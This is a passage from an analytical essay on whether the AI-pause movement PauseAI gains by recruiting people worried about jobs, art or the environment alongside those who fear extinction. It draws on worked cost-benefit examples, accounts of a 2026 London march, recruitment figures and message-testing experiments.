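Marcus Abramovitch went further in the thread, writing that PauseAI's premise "only makes sense if you have extremely high AI extinction probabilities" and if an indefinite pause is the only way to survive. This can't be right in general, because it ignores people who want a pause for other reasons. Some invented numbers show when those people should want a pause.

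Suppose a call-centre worker gives extinction no weight at all. Over the next five years they expect AI to cost them £20,000 in earnings, partly through existing models and partly through new ones. They also expect the new models to bring them £8,000 worth of benefits, such as better medical care and cheaper services. A five-year pause would take away those benefits and prevent only the losses that new models would have caused:

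- If new models would cause 60% of the loss, the pause saves the worker £12,000 and costs them £8,000, so they are £4,000 better off and should favour it.
- If new models would cause 30% of the loss, the pause saves only £6,000, so they are £2,000 worse off and should oppose it.

The break-even share is 40%, and the labour evidence is far too weak for the worker to know whether they are above or below it.

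Suppose the worker gives the risk of extinction a little weight and values their life at £2 million. In the 30% case, the pause breaks even if it lowers their chance of being killed by AI by a tenth of a percentage point. Barnett's 0.001 points would be worth only £20 to them, while his ten points would be worth £200,000. The pause's value to them depends on how much risk it removes, and a person could expect it to remove a tenth of a point, or even several points, without thinking extinction likely.

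Abramovitch had a better argument, that other regulations, such as compulsory testing and registers of models and chips, also slow AI down and do something useful besides. For someone indifferent to extinction, the comparison can be even less favourable to PauseAI. A pause might leave the worker in the example better off, but they would presumably do better still with income support that replaced the whole £20,000, and they would keep the new medicines. A pause is a reasonable second choice for such a person if they don't expect to get the help they would prefer, or if they share Elmore's worry about harms nobody has thought to regulate.

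### When the pause should end

A coalition can put off discussing how the pause should end, but the parties to a treaty probably can't. Finke surveyed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most only specify how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke thinks an AI agreement needs something better, and that a good test for relaxing it would track whether the danger has gone. To write such a test, the parties have to agree on why they wanted the limit as well as on the limit itself. Finke imagines a council of experts trying to decide whether to relax the limit while governments disagree about how to weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI.

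PauseAI's supporters could disagree about when to end a pause. If researchers solved alignment in 2036 and could build new models that reliably do what their owners want, the person who fears extinction would have much less reason to continue the pause. The call-centre worker would have more, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is a better replacement for them. The illustrator may have lost interest years earlier, after winning a law on consent and payment. Finke warns that some groups might spend money to keep a limit in place after AI development has become safe, and a call-centre union would have an understandable motive to do so.

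PauseAI would give a coalition of countries a veto even over safe systems. That could help the call-centre worker, but it is unclear whether governments would use the veto to protect jobs like theirs.

Proposals from people worried about advanced AI also differ widely on timing. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments", which might include mass unemployment but probably not illustrators' complaints. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers a halt lasting decades, because even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it. In Plan A, a scenario from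 the AI Futures Project discussed in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Development would stop at about the level of top human experts. That might be early enough for someone who fears only superintelligence, but the call-centre worker would already be competing with those systems.

A pause may also become harder to maintain over time. In one calculation in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that trails the leader needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months two years later, because computing power has kept growing. Governments would then have less time to detect cheating and respond, so they would need firm public support for strict inspections. By that point, the illustrator and the data-centre neighbour might have got what they wanted and stopped campaigning.

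## What happened when PauseAI appealed to other concerns

PauseAI has tried several times to recruit people who worry about art, copyright or jobs, with mixed results. Most of the evidence comes from its own organisers, who could not count how many people took part in a campaign until 2026.

### Artists and copyright

PauseAI's appeal failed most clearly among artists. The PauseAI Global organiser who later switched to extinction-first messaging once got the administrators of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. If one member in a thousand had joined, PauseAI would have gained 80 recruits, enough for a movement of its size to notice. PauseAI also ran a few media campaigns about copyright, which drew little attention and produced no victories to build on.

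The organiser never worked out why. Perhaps the artists did not see how a pause would help them, since it would leave existing image generators on sale. But a Facebook post may also be a poor way to recruit anyone. Da Rui and Fournes cite research showing that people mostly join movements through someone they already trust, such as Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a risky civil rights campaign. Everyone who applied to take part believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their organising experience, and much less in how strongly they believed. If AI campaigns work the same way, a post from strangers might have failed with any message, including one about extinction.

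People with other concerns do join PauseAI, at least in Australia, where a founding director guessed that they make up about half of new members. That is one volunteer's impression of a small chapter, and it doesn't show which concerns brought people in or whether any of them later came to fear extinction. The guess is compatible with the failure on Facebook, because a group called PauseAI probably attracts people who dislike AI without having to look for them. If so, the open coalition forms largely by itself, and a campaign for artists may add little to it.

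### The jobs campaign

PauseAI Global's most ambitious attempt at entry-point messaging is "AI is not just coming for your job", a campaign its chapters were running in mid-2026. Da Rui and Fournes call concern about employment an "accessible entry point" into a conversation about catastrophic risk. The campaign is fairly open about this, since "not just" in the slogan indicates that it is about more than jobs.

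They give detailed results only for France, which they present as an example of what a strong chapter can do. PauseAI France ran a public survey that Le Monde reported on, published an opinion piece in Le Nouvel Obs, held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities, brought in six partner organisations and collected more than seventy testimonies. Supporters also sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 or more emails through Activoice, a tool for sending a personalised message in under a minute.

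A thousand emails is a respectable result for one country, given that PauseAI's previous coordinated campaign, about the AI summit in India, produced thousands across fourteen countries. But the French chapter already had more than a hundred paying members, and a hundred of them sending ten emails each would account for the whole thousand. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many new people the campaign reached.

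None of the published figures shows anyone moving from worrying about jobs to worrying about extinction. The counts of emails, partners and testimonies measure activity, and a supporter could contribute to all of them while thinking only about employment. PauseAI could easily ask each of the about 200 people who apply to volunteer every month what worries them most, and repeat the question six months later. The answers would show whether people's concerns had changed, but wouldn't prove that the campaign had changed them, because AI news might have done so instead.

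### The London march of February 2026

The open coalition had a fuller test on 28 February 2026, when PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together through King's Cross in London. According to Transformer, Pull the Plug was a few months old. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had also helped to start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Assemble, which campaigns for such assemblies in general, and Mad Youth Organise also joined the march. In an invitation, PauseAI called it the first coalition march of AI activist groups.

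PauseAI put the turnout at more than 300. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled "thousands", far above every other count. Even 300 was far more than the few dozen who had protested outside Google DeepMind the previous summer.

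It is unclear how much of the increase came from Pull the Plug. Miller said the two groups were equally represented, which would give PauseAI about 150 marchers, though he thought this figure slightly low because many people had come for both. Another marcher guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would give PauseAI about 75, hardly more than it had drawn by itself eight months earlier. PauseAI's own following may therefore not have grown much.

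Speakers and marchers raised a wide range of complaints. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, talked about autonomous weapons and compared AI with the arrival of nuclear weapons, when countries also had to cooperate. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children. Transformer's reporter often heard marchers talk about data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything."

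The most detailed account by a marcher is *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (philh, 2026). philh expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, and had never been to a protest before. The chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" was well received, but philh found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and sensed a general left-wing hostility to big technology companies. Afterwards, philh still felt positive about PauseAI and might attend another of its protests, but probably not one organised jointly with a group philh disliked.

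Another marcher, Sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, objecting to "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" as the worst possible basis for a popular front. These two reactions show that a coalition can annoy people on both sides, but not how many others felt the same.

The accounts also differ on whether PauseAI talked about extinction. The supporter who commented under da Rui and Fournes's post remembered a speech by a PauseAI representative that didn't mention it. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk, and philh heard "a few references to human extinction" during the day. These accounts are compatible because PauseAI had more than one speaker, and the supporter may have been thinking of Tavera's speech on weapons.

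The disagreement about the assembly after the march is more serious. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who came because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". If so, this would be the best evidence so far that a broad appeal leads people to PauseAI's position. The same supporter, who was there, denies this. By their account, people discussed their worries at tables of about eight, then one person from each table summarised them for the room. The supporter says extinction came up in several summaries because some people already feared it when they arrived, and does not think anyone changed their mind.

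Philh's description supports the supporter's version. At philh's table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things, and the summary mentioned extinction first in a long list. Another table agreed that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp, a much smaller measure than an international treaty.

The organisers had also chosen the demand in advance. In its invitation, PauseAI called on the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, on condition that all the other companies paused too and independent auditors checked them. Anyone who turned up was therefore marching for a pause, whether or not they cared much about it. The coalition's joint statement, reported in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), included demands for citizens' assemblies and a global pause,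 each of which one of the partners already wanted.

Da Rui and Fournes's claim has some support. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, who described herself as a mother and a creative worker, wrote a week later, "We were asking for a pause." She had apparently adopted the demand as her own. But the march she was describing had been advertised that way, and she might have liked the idea before she came. The assembly looks much more like an alliance of people with different worries than a group of converts.

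A clear demand can also attract people whom a general protest would put off. In *Stop AI march*, Sloan describes joining a San Francisco march held by a separate campaign, Stop the AI Race, which asked company heads to commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same. Sloan would have avoided a march against AI in general, but admired a demand that companies could conceivably meet. The London march made almost the same demand, which suggests that philh objected to the speakers rather than the demand.

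### The surge of September 2026

PauseAI UK's largest reported influx of supporters came after a warning about extinction. In mid-September, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days. Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks," and credited Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, for telling the public that AI researchers seriously believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

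The surge counts against the view that extinction is too strange or frightening to recruit people. It was many times larger than the February march or the French email campaign, although signing up online takes much less effort than marching. The report gives no attendance figure for the protest that followed at Downing Street. The surge also fits Miller's expectation that PauseAI would grow as AI became more powerful.

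But Foot also mentions stories that month about rogue AI agents hacking companies, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Some people may have joined because of the hacking. Others may have listened because the warnings came from researchers at an AI company, and would have ignored the same words on a PauseAI leaflet. The surge shows that fear of extinction can accompany very fast recruitment, but PauseAI cannot easily create those conditions.

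PauseAI UK called a March Against AI Extinction for 21 November, and Pull the Plug called a separate March Against The Machines for 5 December, reusing a name from February. Their turnouts could not show whether extinction or present-day harms drew more people, because PauseAI UK had just gained a large number of contacts, the groups had different organisers, and some people could attend both. Miller has said that turnout always depends heavily on how much work goes into organising, and he blamed one small protest in February 2025 on having been busy. A proper comparison would have to vary the message while keeping the organisers, the mailing list and the effort the same.

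### Experiments on messages

Experiments can do this, because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. They have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present-day harms. In their statement on the 2023 open letter, Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, argued that it does. An essay in Scientific American made a similar argument, contrasting wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography with the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

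Hoes and Gilardi examined the question in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder, summarises the results as showing that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

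Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that hearing about extinction doesn't stop people worrying about jobs, which counts against the claim about distraction, at least for the public. It is less conclusive about journalists and legislators, who have limited time and may drop one subject to deal with another even if they still care about both. It also doesn't show whether hearing about jobs makes people worry about extinction, which PauseAI's jobs campaign depends on.

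Social Change Lab, which is based in Britain, looked at what makes people act. In a trial in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to do something. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. The forum post gives these scores on the trial's index:

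| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index gives the top message exactly 100, so it presumably scores the other messages relative to that one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act, and the table does not show how many extra people each message would persuade. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition by the end. This is better evidence than a stated intention, but the petition asked for AI regulation, which someone can want without wanting a pause.

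The result still counts against leading with extinction, and it gives only moderate support to PauseAI's jobs campaign. The environmental message did best, but PauseAI might persuade people to act on environmental grounds and then find that they wanted a planning decision rather than a halt to frontier AI.

The founder goes further and argues that campaigners should lead with concrete harms because these get people to act. The post contrasts the 300 people at the London march with more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is weak because signing a petition is much easier than spending a Saturday marching, and the petitioners wanted to stop a building. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) makes a similar case for moving public messages towards nearer harms, such as harms to employment, relationships and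 mental health.

The study that Ng criticised as a search for effective propaganda is probably Social Change Lab's, though he doesn't name the group. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he describes a large British test in which the extinction message largely failed, while messages about warfare and the environment resonated better and messages about job loss and harm to children motivated people to act. If this is the same study, his account does not independently confirm its findings.

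Transformer reported that Social Change Lab had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, while environmental damage made people most willing to act. Becoming an activist takes more than willingness, and may involve years of meetings. Social Change Lab's Manifund proposal to fund its experiments, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, listed the risk that messages which work in a controlled test might fail in a real campaign.

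Average scores can also miss a message's effect on the people a movement most needs. If 50,000 British adults joined PauseAI in September, they would be roughly one in every 1,100 adults, so a trial the size of Social Change Lab's would include only about three of them. If a message recruited those three but left almost everyone else unmoved, the average score would barely change. The average matters a great deal for a petition or an election, but it may matter much less for finding a few thousand committed volunteers.

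The timing of a test also matters. Social Change Lab's researchers noticed that anger about child safety rose in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images peaked. Their trial took place six months before Coxon's warning, so an appeal to extinction risk might score better now.

Politicians may also respond differently from the public. The founder says a three-person team at ControlAI used warnings about extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures.
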